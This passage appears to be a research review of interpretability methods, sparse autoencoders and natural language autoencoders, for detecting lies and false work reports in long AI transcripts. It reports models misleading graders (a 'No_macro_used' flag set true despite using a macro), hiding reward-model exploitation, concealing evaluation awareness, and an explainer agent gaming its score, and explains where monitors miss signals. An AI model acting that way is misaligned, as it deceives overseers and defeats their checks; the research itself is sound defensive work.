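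The stored tests didn't include which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had run. A rule that only counted the marks, and so didn't depend on their exact positions, still reached 0.969. There is little evidence that the scorers used these shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. But a scorer could have got a high score by using the shortcuts, and the current version of Delphi has a related flaw because it always marks the same position in its fuzzing negatives.

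Longer text could introduce new shortcuts. A failed test run usually prints more output than a successful one, so transcripts with false reports might be longer on average. A scorer could then separate them from their twins by length alone. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get on the same passages without using the label. Shuffling the labels between features is another useful check. In one of Chen's simulation tests, which used passages cut at random positions, a scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was using the labels.

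### How reliable the scores are

Even a fair test can give different results each time. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC near 1 means that a feature gets about the same score under every condition, and an ICC below 0.5 is usually considered poor. The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

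| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection is fairly reliable when the explainer or the wording changes, but none of the methods is reliable when the passages change. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages hide this instability. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, even though individual features' scores rose and fell.

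Changing the corpus can legitimately change the results, since a feature for legal language may do badly on computer code. That doesn't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. Part of the instability may come from basing each label on at most ten short passages, and the researchers did not test whether more passages would help.

If short-window and long-window labels were written from different draws of passages, the draw could easily affect their scores more than the window length. A fair comparison would use the same active tokens to write both kinds of label, repeat this for several draws, and score all the labels on the same held-out transcripts. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC across draws is below 0.5.

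### Features that miss similar text

Even when the score is high, a feature may also often stay inactive on text that fits its label. Tian and colleagues define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to its known examples. They gave a language model 15 examples for each feature, without a label, asked it to write new ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

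In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain the low sensitivity, since human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

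Only 82 of the 1,347 features, or about 6%, had poor sensitivity, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding that most interpretable features do. However, the study excluded features that didn't activate on short snippets and features that were rarely active. Deception features are likely to fall into one or both of these groups, so their sensitivity could be much lower. Average sensitivity also fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. A feature in a large SAE might therefore be correctly labelled as responding to false work reports and still miss many of them.

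### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer agent can test its explanations instead of writing a label from a fixed set of passages. *SAGE* (2025) has an agent propose several explanations for a feature, test them on the model and refine them. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* lets agents run experiments on new sentences, on the premise that some features seem impossible to explain only because explainers get a single attempt.

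This approach suits long-range features in principle, since an agent could write its own matched pairs. Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent with Claude Haiku 4.5. It could also write sentences that should leave the feature inactive, look for counterexamples to its own hypothesis and steer the studied model. In one case, it found that a feature that appeared to be about the word "video" responded to recorded evidence.

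On average, though, the agent did no better than the standard pipeline. Across 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6% on a combination of detection, fuzzing and text similarity scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. The agent and Delphi each scored highest on 13 features. Human experts scored highest on the remaining one and averaged 67.6%, even though they could also test prompts and steer the model.

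Parkhamchuk and Payne consider this weak evidence that the SAE features limit the scores. Their examples also support another explanation, that the scorer handles qualified labels badly. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A human expert noticed that the feature was also active on "thus far" and "to date", but the more complete label scored only 59%. An accurate deception label will nearly always need a qualification, such as "when an earlier result contradicts the claim", so it could score low for the same reason.

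The agent also learned to optimize for its score. In one run, it made 45 attempts to rephrase a label for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used steering, because the results didn't raise its score. In runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, it tended to lose track of its earlier findings, and an explainer given 40 complete transcripts may have the same problem. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, about 10 to 45 times the $0.0375 estimated above for reading those transcripts once.

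Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give their agent a more demanding target. A language model uses the label to write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that shouldn't. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the second group that leaves it inactive, the score is

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A label scores well only if both shares are high. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 91.4% and *SAGE* scored 78.3%. Each used a little under 0.8 million tokens per feature.

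This measure would score the lie-tracking feature quite differently than a test with random negatives would. Given the label "claims that tests pass", the language model would probably write short prompts with no test results. The feature would stay inactive, so A and the score would both be 0. That score would show that the label was wrong, but the agent would find the right one only if it tried adding a failed test run to the prompt.

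Its tools don't encourage this. One inserts every word in the vocabulary into a very short template to see which ones activate the feature. The agent still reached 88.5% after refining its labels when it started from a template containing only the inserted word. This suggests many features in a small model need little context, but the method would give the agent no useful starting point for a feature that compares a claim with an earlier record.

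### Deception in long Diplomacy games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model's play changed during training on the game. Transcripts were about 50,000 tokens long, and the researchers analysed them with both SAE features and summaries.

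The SAE analysis split each transcript into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens and ran Gemma 3 27B over them. It looked for features whose activity in the player's own messages changed during training, labelled them with the method of Paulo and colleagues, and grouped similar ones into "meta-features". In the other analysis, one language model summarized each transcript in about 10,000 tokens, then summarized each group of 36 summaries in another 10,000. A second model read the results and proposed hypotheses about how the play had changed.

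To test each hypothesis, they showed language models two 250-token samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 meta-features and 9 of 20 single features, but for only 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summaries. Three experts in language-model Diplomacy, however, rated the summary hypotheses highest, judging 90% of them helpful, compared with 85% of the meta-features and 63% of the single features.

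The short samples may explain much of this disagreement. One summary hypothesis was that the model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers. It did not pass the test, although this is the kind of deception a monitor should catch. A judge needs to see both the friendly message and the hostile plan to recognise this deception, and 250 tokens will rarely contain both. Yan and colleagues also suggest that short samples put the summary hypotheses at a particular disadvantage, and they call for SAEs with longer context windows.

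The successful features mostly described things visible in the immediate text, such as a habit of talking like Napoleon. One exception tracked duplicate messages, which the model had learned to send because it earned a small reward for each message. A message is a duplicate only in relation to an earlier one, so this feature may have depended on both messages, although it could also have responded to typical wording. Keyword matching confirmed that the model did send duplicates.

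A span of 1,024 tokens covers only about 2% of a game, so features could not have responded to a promise made much earlier. The features also reflect what Gemma represented while processing text written by another model, Qwen3-235B. They could help find a broken promise in the transcript, but they are not evidence of what Qwen represented when it made the promise.

### Starting from worrying transcripts

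According to the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team typically finds transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, then looks for important features that are active in them. Because this method doesn't start from a label search, a misleading label doesn't prevent the team from finding a feature. Labels still help people interpret those features.

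The difficulty is the number of features. With just under 300 active features per token, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, a transcript of 6,000 tokens could contain up to 1.8 million activations, many of which reflect syntax or particular words. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its published account of testing that model, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of features, but still described studying transcripts through SAE features as "unwieldy". *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reduces the number of features by training SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn.

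Matched pairs are a strict form of contrasting prompts. At the word "pass", a researcher would compare at most a few hundred active features in each transcript, which would eliminate the completion feature. Repeating the comparison over many pairs, on subjects other than software tests, would remove features that differed by chance or responded only to test results. The researcher could then give the few remaining features to an explainer, along with the earlier text that differs between the paired transcripts.

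## Training features on longer stretches of text

Better passages and fairer scoring can only improve the labels of features that an SAE already has. If the SAE has no feature for a misleading reply, an explainer has nothing to label, however much text it reads. Standard SAEs could easily lack such a feature, because they are trained to reconstruct each token's activation separately, and the training objective doesn't reward describing a reply as a whole. Four newer designs change the training.

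| Design | What the training asks for | One strength per feature for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal SAE | Rebuild each token's activation, with some features staying similar between adjacent tokens | Token |
| Turn-averaged SAE | Rebuild the average activation of a turn | Turn |
| Chunk-level SAE | Rebuild a passage's average activation, or predict its neighbour's | Passage of 32 to 512 tokens |
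| Persistent SAE | Rebuild each token's activation from strengths that fade gradually | Token |

### Why standard training favours local features

Many SAEs limit the number of active features to a fixed average per token, such as 20. Suppose a 300-token reply is misleading throughout, and the studied model represents this at every token. For the SAE to capture this, a "misleading reply" feature would have to be among the roughly 20 active features at all 300 tokens, competing each time with features for the current word, its grammar and what is likely to come next.

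If the features' directions are at right angles to each other, leaving out a feature that contributes a vector of length c adds c² to the squared error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the misleading quality contributes length 1 at every token and the weakest of the 20 features kept at each token contributes length 2. Leaving out the misleading quality adds 1 to the error at each token, while leaving out the weakest of the 20 would add 4. Training therefore favours leaving out the misleading quality at all 300 tokens, even though this adds 300 to the total error, far more than leaving out any single word would.

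Averaging the activations over the 300 tokens before computing feature strengths would help. The misleading quality is the same at every token, so it still contributes length 1 to the average, while a feature for a word that occurs once contributes only 2/300, or about 0.007. Averaging the feature strengths afterwards wouldn't help, since the average of 300 zeros is zero.

A quality near the cut-off would be included at some tokens and left out at others. Its feature would switch on and off in a seemingly random pattern, which a label like "misleading replies" wouldn't describe. An explainer could describe the pattern more accurately but couldn't change when the feature activates.

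The argument applies to qualities spread over a whole reply, such as a lasting aim to mislead, but not to the lie-tracking feature in the matched pair, which is active at a single word. A standard SAE could learn that feature if the contradiction changes the activation at that word enough.

### Agreement between adjacent tokens

The Temporal SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues put 20% of the features in a high-level group and the rest in a low-level group. Training minimises

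loss = |x − x_high|² + |x − x_all|² + C

Here x_high is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, and x_all is the reconstruction from all the features. The term C is low when the high-level features at a token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from other texts. For text i in a batch of N texts, it is

C = −log( e^s(i,i) / (e^s(i,1) + … + e^s(i,N)) )

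where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the high-level strengths at the current token of text i and those at the previous token of text j. The full version averages this over the batch and adds the same term with the two tokens exchanged.

In a batch of three texts, if a token has a similarity of 0.9 with its own predecessor and 0.1 with the other two, C is about 0.64. If the similarity were 0.9 with all three, C would rise to 1.10, so features that never changed would not lower C.

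Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their features were better than those of standard SAEs at showing the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at showing the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as standard ones. In Gemma, the Temporal SAE captured 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 76% for the standard SAE.

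The researchers also used the features to examine a data set in which people had chosen the less harmful of two replies. Features for crime and violence were more active on the rejected replies, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations, a pattern nobody had searched for. The researchers traced the unexpected pattern to a flaw in the data, since raters often had to choose between a harmful reply and a short, irrelevant one.

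Bhalla and colleagues list a speaker's intent among the high-level variables, but they did not test for it. Agreement between adjacent tokens is a fairly weak requirement for something that should last a whole conversation. Luo and colleagues measured how long the signals lasted and found no clear difference between the high-level and low-level groups. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, made the features 11 percentage points better at identifying which question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech.

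A feature that is active only on a false claim would fit poorly in the high-level group, because C penalises sudden changes. The low-level group has no such penalty, so the SAE could still learn the feature there. Someone using a Temporal SAE to look for lies should therefore check both groups.

### The average of a turn

A turn-averaged SAE treats each message from the user or the assistant as one unit. For a turn of n tokens, Der and colleagues compute

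x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and train an ordinary SAE to minimise |x̄ − x̄′|², where x̄′ is its reconstruction of x̄. Each turn gets one set of about 128 active features, whatever its length. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel out in the average, while a topic or tone that lasts for the whole turn remains.

They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using about 1.58 million assistant turns from real chats. They also trained a standard SAE on the same data for comparison. To list the standard SAE's features for a whole turn, they added up each feature's strength over all the tokens and kept the 128 features with the highest totals.

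One of the turns was a wrong answer to a number puzzle: "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The standard features covered digits and numerical reasoning, but none indicated that the answer was wrong.

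This looks promising for deception, since whether an answer is wrong is a property of the whole sentence. But the researchers chose the example by browsing for clear contrasts, and they report no comparison with a correct answer. If the models in the chat data usually got such puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzles could have been given the same label. Changing 95 to 88 and checking whether the feature stops activating would settle this. Even if it does stop, the feature would not be a lie detector, because there is no evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong.

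Larger comparisons gave opposite results depending on the task. In a matching test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It was right 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with standard features ranked by their highest strength at any token. The standard features often refer to particular words, which makes a turn easy to identify.

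In a coverage test, Claude summarised each turn under 24 headings, including topic, tone and intent. Sonnet then judged which of two lists of features described the turn more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of these comparisons on average, but that figure includes some very weak alternatives, one of which won only 3.4% of its comparisons. Turn-averaged features won 79.7% against the strongest alternative, which was the standard features ranked by highest strength.

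The result depends on the judge setup. Sonnet showed no preference for turn-averaged features (49.1%) when the researchers supplied the start of its answer, a common way to control the format. Judges in three other setups preferred them 62.7% to 83.1% of the time. Turn-averaged features also did better on a measure of coverage that used no judge, but by a smaller margin. The average similarity between their descriptions and the summaries was 0.663, compared with 0.617 for the other features. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

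### Long documents and a 14-turn conversation

An average has the same number of entries however many tokens go into it, so a turn-averaged SAE can process a whole document at once. Der and colleagues tried this on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of the average training turn. The turn-averaged features included macroeconomics for a financial document of 26,920 tokens and computer graphics for a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in 3D scenes. The standard features missed both topics. For the grass paper, the turn-averaged features also included "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which was not a close match.

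These two documents were selected from about 50. The features identified subjects that run through the whole text, which is very different from identifying a contradiction between token 1,200 and token 6,000.

The researchers also used turn-averaged features to trace why a model produced a particular reply. An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature affects features in later layers and the output. With standard features, the graph needs a node for each active feature at every token. For a 6,000-token transcript with 40 turns, using four layers and 128 active features per layer, that means about 3.1 million possible nodes, compared with about 20,500 for turn-averaged features.

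The researchers built a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They automatically pruned the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, then followed the strongest connections by hand. The feature for repetitive text led back to "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules", and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With standard features, the connections led to chemical compound names and JSON, a data format, and the researchers found no feature for detecting adversarial prompts.

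Standard SAEs may still be able to learn such features. In another experiment in the same paper, a standard SAE for a different layer had features for jailbroken personas. The traced conversation is also a single example, and the researchers simplified its graph by hand.

A more controlled test used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each giving a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of those instructions. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the paragraph about showing mathematical steps had a share of attribution 0.8 percentage points higher than its 6.2% share for a neutral question. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, by between 0.3 and 1.8 points. Standard features did about as well, so averaging made the graph smaller but no better at finding the relevant paragraph. The same method could show whether "All tests pass" draws on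 the failed test run, although shifts this small might be hard to distinguish from noise in a long transcript.

### Passages and their neighbours

*Beyond Token Scale* also averages activations before encoding them, but over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of turns. Let a and b be the average activations of two adjacent passages from the same document, and let D(a) be the SAE's output for input a. The paper compares three objectives.

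- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the passage's own average, by minimising |D(a) − a|².
- Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbour's average, by minimising ½(|D(a) − b|² + |D(b) − a|²).
- Joint-Chunk does both. All the features help rebuild a, and half of them also have to predict b, with a quarter of the weight in the main experiments.

Cross-Chunk trains features by predicting one passage from a neighbouring one. The two passages usually share a subject but differ in their exact words, so this training should favour features that represent meaning over those that represent wording.

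The researchers trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with a billion tokens from the Pile, and trained a standard SAE and a Temporal SAE on the same text. They checked 1,000 randomly chosen features from each for a high-level meaning. A feature passed if at least six of ten passages where it was strongly active shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. For Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% for the standard SAE, so standard training produces some high-level features, but about half as many.

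They also tested features for backtracking, or abandoning one plan and trying another. They chose one backtracking feature from each SAE and fixed its threshold, then rewrote the test passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from the standard and Temporal SAEs detected under 5%. This is a meaningful improvement on the features that Ma and colleagues examined, many of which responded to stock phrases. But one round of rewriting is an easier test than ten rounds of searching for counterexamples, so the Mean-Chunk feature might still depend on some other cue.

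The Temporal SAE had the highest recall across the reasoning patterns tested on the original passages, which still contained the cue words. A test on natural text alone would therefore have missed the difference. Tests on lies that come with stock phrases could miss a similar difference.

Cross-Chunk did best at finding the other passage from the same document when the two had few words in common. The correct passage was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. This suggests that predicting a neighbouring passage encourages features for a shared subject. It is less clear that this training would encourage features for lying. A lasting aim to mislead could help predict the next passage if it affects what the model writes there, but a single false sentence might not change what follows.

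All these SAEs have a more basic limitation for contextual falsehoods, because the studied model reads each passage without the text before it. The last 512 tokens of the two transcripts in the matched pair are identical, so their average activations would be identical too, and no feature could distinguish them. A researcher could instead let the model read the full transcript and then average the activations over only the last passage, but the published results do not show how well features trained that way would work.

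### A decay rate for each feature

The Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues keep a running state for each feature. If aⱼ(t) is the strength of feature j at token t, its state is

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ·hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)·aⱼ(t)

and the SAE rebuilds the activation from the states. Training sets λⱼ, which is between 0 and 0.999. When λⱼ is near 0, the state follows the current token. When it is near 1, the state changes slowly and combines many tokens. Nobody has to decide in advance which features should be slow. If keeping a feature's past strength helps rebuild later activations, its λⱼ tends to rise.

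Luo and colleagues trained these SAEs on sequences of 256 tokens from the Pile. Most features were fast. The slowest 1% were nearly as useful for identifying a text's subject as features the researchers had selected using the correct answers. In Gemma 2 2B, however, automatic labels scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. The scoring used each feature's strength at the token rather than its running state, so it may have missed some of what the slow features represent. Slow features were also relatively more active on punctuation and conjunctions, which give an explainer little information.

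The researchers then tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent reads. They used recorded runs of Llama 3.3 70B acting as the agent in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. They compared runs in which an attack failed with runs that contained no injection. They left out successful attacks so that a detector couldn't succeed by detecting a suspicious bank transfer.

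A separate model, Gemma 2 2B, read these runs as a monitor. For each type of feature in the monitor, the researchers trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text and tested it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAE features were best at the start, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew, while slow features kept a clearer signal. The researchers also asked the monitor whether it should flag the run and pushed its activation along each probe's direction. The slow-feature direction changed its answer the most at every distance.

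This comes closer than the other experiments to what deception monitoring needs, because the detector has to respond to evidence from earlier in the text. But it is not clear that the running state carries the signal. Among Luo and colleagues' examples of slow features, the highest λ is 0.918. A state with that value halves about every 8 tokens, so almost nothing would remain after 350. Some of the other slow features may last longer, but repeated activation probably explains much of the signal. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the running state and repeated activation contribute. The later text could also differ between the two kinds of run, for instance if the agent remarked on the hidden instruction.

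Even at the maximum λ of 0.999, only about 0.8% of the state's original value (0.999^4800) would remain after 4,800 tokens, too little to carry the test result across the gap in the matched pair. The SAE could still detect the contradiction only if the studied model's attention brought the test result forward. The activations also came from a monitor reading the agent's transcript, so the experiment does not show what the agent itself represented.

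### One false sentence in a long turn

Averaging helps with qualities that last and hurts with events that are brief. Suppose the model represents falsehood along some direction, with a signal of 6 at each of the four tokens in one false sentence and 0 elsewhere. In an honest turn of 500 tokens, the average signal is

(4 × 6 + 496 × 0) / 500 = 0.048

A signal of 0.5 at every token, such as one for a slightly evasive tone, would still average 0.5. That is ten times the average of the falsehood signal, although the tone signal was only a twelfth as strong at the false sentence.

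Averaging also reduces random variation, so a fairer comparison divides each signal by the variation that remains. If the variation at each token has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent across tokens, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The table gives this ratio for a stretch that includes the whole false sentence, except in the first row, which uses one token from that sentence.

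| Tokens averaged | False sentence: average signal | False sentence: ratio | Constant tone: ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| 6,000 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 38.7 |

Averaging over 500 tokens makes the false sentence hard to distinguish from chance, and averaging over the whole transcript hides it. The constant tone becomes easier to detect as the averaging window grows. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real ratios would be different. The signal from the false sentence would also weaken less if the model continued to represent the falsehood after the sentence ended. But with only about 128 features active per turn, one with a signal as weak as 0.048 would probably not be among them.

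Slow features in a Persistent SAE have a similar problem. With a λ of 0.999, a strength of 10 at one token adds only 0.01 to the state, so a feature has to stay active for many tokens before its state builds up.

Work on probes supports the concern about dilution. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones, where the harmful part could be a small fraction of the text. One of the paper's solutions avoids the dilution by using the highest token score instead of the average. Another averages the scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest of those averages. In the table, ten tokens also gives the best ratio for the false sentence, because it is the shortest length listed that covers all four of the sentence's tokens.

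Taking the highest value also has a drawback, because a longer text is more likely to contain a high one by chance. If values varied independently, the highest of 500 tokens would typically be about 3, and the highest of 6,000 just under 4. A signal of 6 would still stand out, but a signal of 3 would not. Kramár and colleagues could learn what to look for from labelled examples, which an SAE does not have.

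A turn-averaged feature also can't show where in a turn something happened. Running the SAE on single tokens doesn't solve this, because it reconstructs them with an error of 1.80, on a scale where an output of all zeros would score 1. Der and colleagues therefore built a nested SAE, in which half of the features are trained to reconstruct the turn's average and all of them together to reconstruct each token. Its error was 0.167 on single tokens and 0.116 on averages, compared with 0.162 and 0.097 for the SAEs that specialise in each. It identified the wrong answer to the number puzzle, but the judge found that its features described a turn less completely than those of either specialised SAE.

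### No test on strategic lying

The experiments with these four designs concern topic, style, error, reasoning patterns and injected instructions. None tests whether a feature responds when a model lies strategically.

The closest experiment is a smaller one by Der and colleagues on personas. They used a system prompt to instruct Qwen either to invent facts and present them confidently as true or to state only what it was certain about. They then looked for features that were more active under the first instruction. The feature with the largest ratio in the turn-averaged SAE was 45 times as active on the invented answers, but its label was "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events". That is nearly the opposite of confident invention, so anyone searching the labels for deception would have missed this feature.

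Following an instruction to invent facts may produce knowing falsehoods, but it isn't the same as misleading someone to achieve a goal. The replies also differed in wording, so the features could be responding to a confident style. The standard SAE had a feature with a similar ratio (42), labelled "Preposition/conjunction tokens in fabricated factual narrative contexts". The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer turn-averaged features for detecting fabrication.

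Tests that do use lies have relied on standard SAEs. Moustafa and colleagues found no clear gain from SAE features over full activations, but they averaged feature strengths after per-token selection. A turn-averaged SAE averages before selecting features, so it might preserve a weak, constant signal that their method lost. Dilution may also explain why the difference found in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* disappeared over whole conversations.

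The Among Us statements that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected would make a good first test. Turn-averaged features are most likely to have an advantage in detecting an impostor's lasting aim to mislead, which doesn't depend on any single false statement. The studied model would need to read the game up to each statement, and the statements should be short enough for a falsehood to remain detectable after averaging. Researchers could use a nested SAE to look for both the aim and the false statements in the same activations, and its token-level strengths could show which words in a suspicious turn to check.

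## Explaining a feature without the surrounding text

The newer SAE designs change which features exist, but an explainer still has to name those features from passages of text. For a feature that depends on distant text, a method that describes activations in words may avoid this limitation. When the studied model reaches "pass" in the matched pair, its activations at that token must already contain whatever information it is using from the test results, so the method needs no display window.

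It still needs a long collection context, and it can't recover information that the model has discarded or left at an earlier position to retrieve later.

### From an activation to text and back

A team at Anthropic published a method of this kind in May. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the studied model. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Training repeats four steps:

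1. The studied model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token. They take it from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one word. It writes four or five short snippets describing h.
3. The reconstructor reads the snippets, but neither h nor the original text, and outputs a vector.
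4. Training adjusts both models to bring that vector closer to h.

If z is the explanation and R(z) is the reconstructor's output, the loss is

loss = E[ |h − R(z)|² ]

where E is the average over activations and explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error. Nothing in this loss requires readable English, so a further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style.

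The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / E[ |h − h̄|² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 to 0.8. So English text can capture most of the variation in an activation, but a signal for lying could easily be in the part it misses. If that signal accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the score only from, say, 0.70 to 0.69.

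Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 6,000-token transcript would take about 3 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In the matched pair, though, a researcher would need to explain only the word "pass" and perhaps a few tokens around it.

### Unspoken beliefs in audits

One of their cases resembles the matched pair. Claude Opus 4.6 received an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, with an instruction to use a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to it. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model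 noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

An attribution graph supports the account of where the answer came from, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The graph doesn't confirm the references to deception. The answer was correct, so only the suggestion that the tool had produced it was misleading.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro in a script but used one, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. This is a contextual falsehood because the script does use a macro. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

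The researchers also measured evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They took the explanations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to a test or benchmark in any of them. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% in a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

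Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it by steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness and by rewriting prompts to be more realistic. The measured rates mostly moved as expected. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The failure-memory feature in the matched pair poses the same difficulty.

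The numbers also depend on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, because each has 50 explanations that could be flagged. The method can also miss beliefs. In a blackmail scenario, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, and even explanations at tokens next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. An explanation that doesn't mention deception is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

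The largest test was an audit of a model organism, a variant of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. Agents with an SAE found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the underlying idea of exploiting flaws in reward models.

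That is a clear improvement, although the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of its output may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden aim, but it does to anyone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular token.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested something closer to a lie. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it made up the missing information without admitting it. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Transcripts without fabrication produced a false alarm about 1% of the time.

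Averaging the activations over more of the invented passage made detection more likely, until the window grew longer than the passage. Detection then became less likely, as one would expect from dilution. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

### False details in the explanations

The main fault of NLAs is confabulation, meaning that explanations contain claims that aren't true. In one example, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the text the studied model had read, and found several patterns:

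- Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but named a source that the passage didn't mention.
- Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
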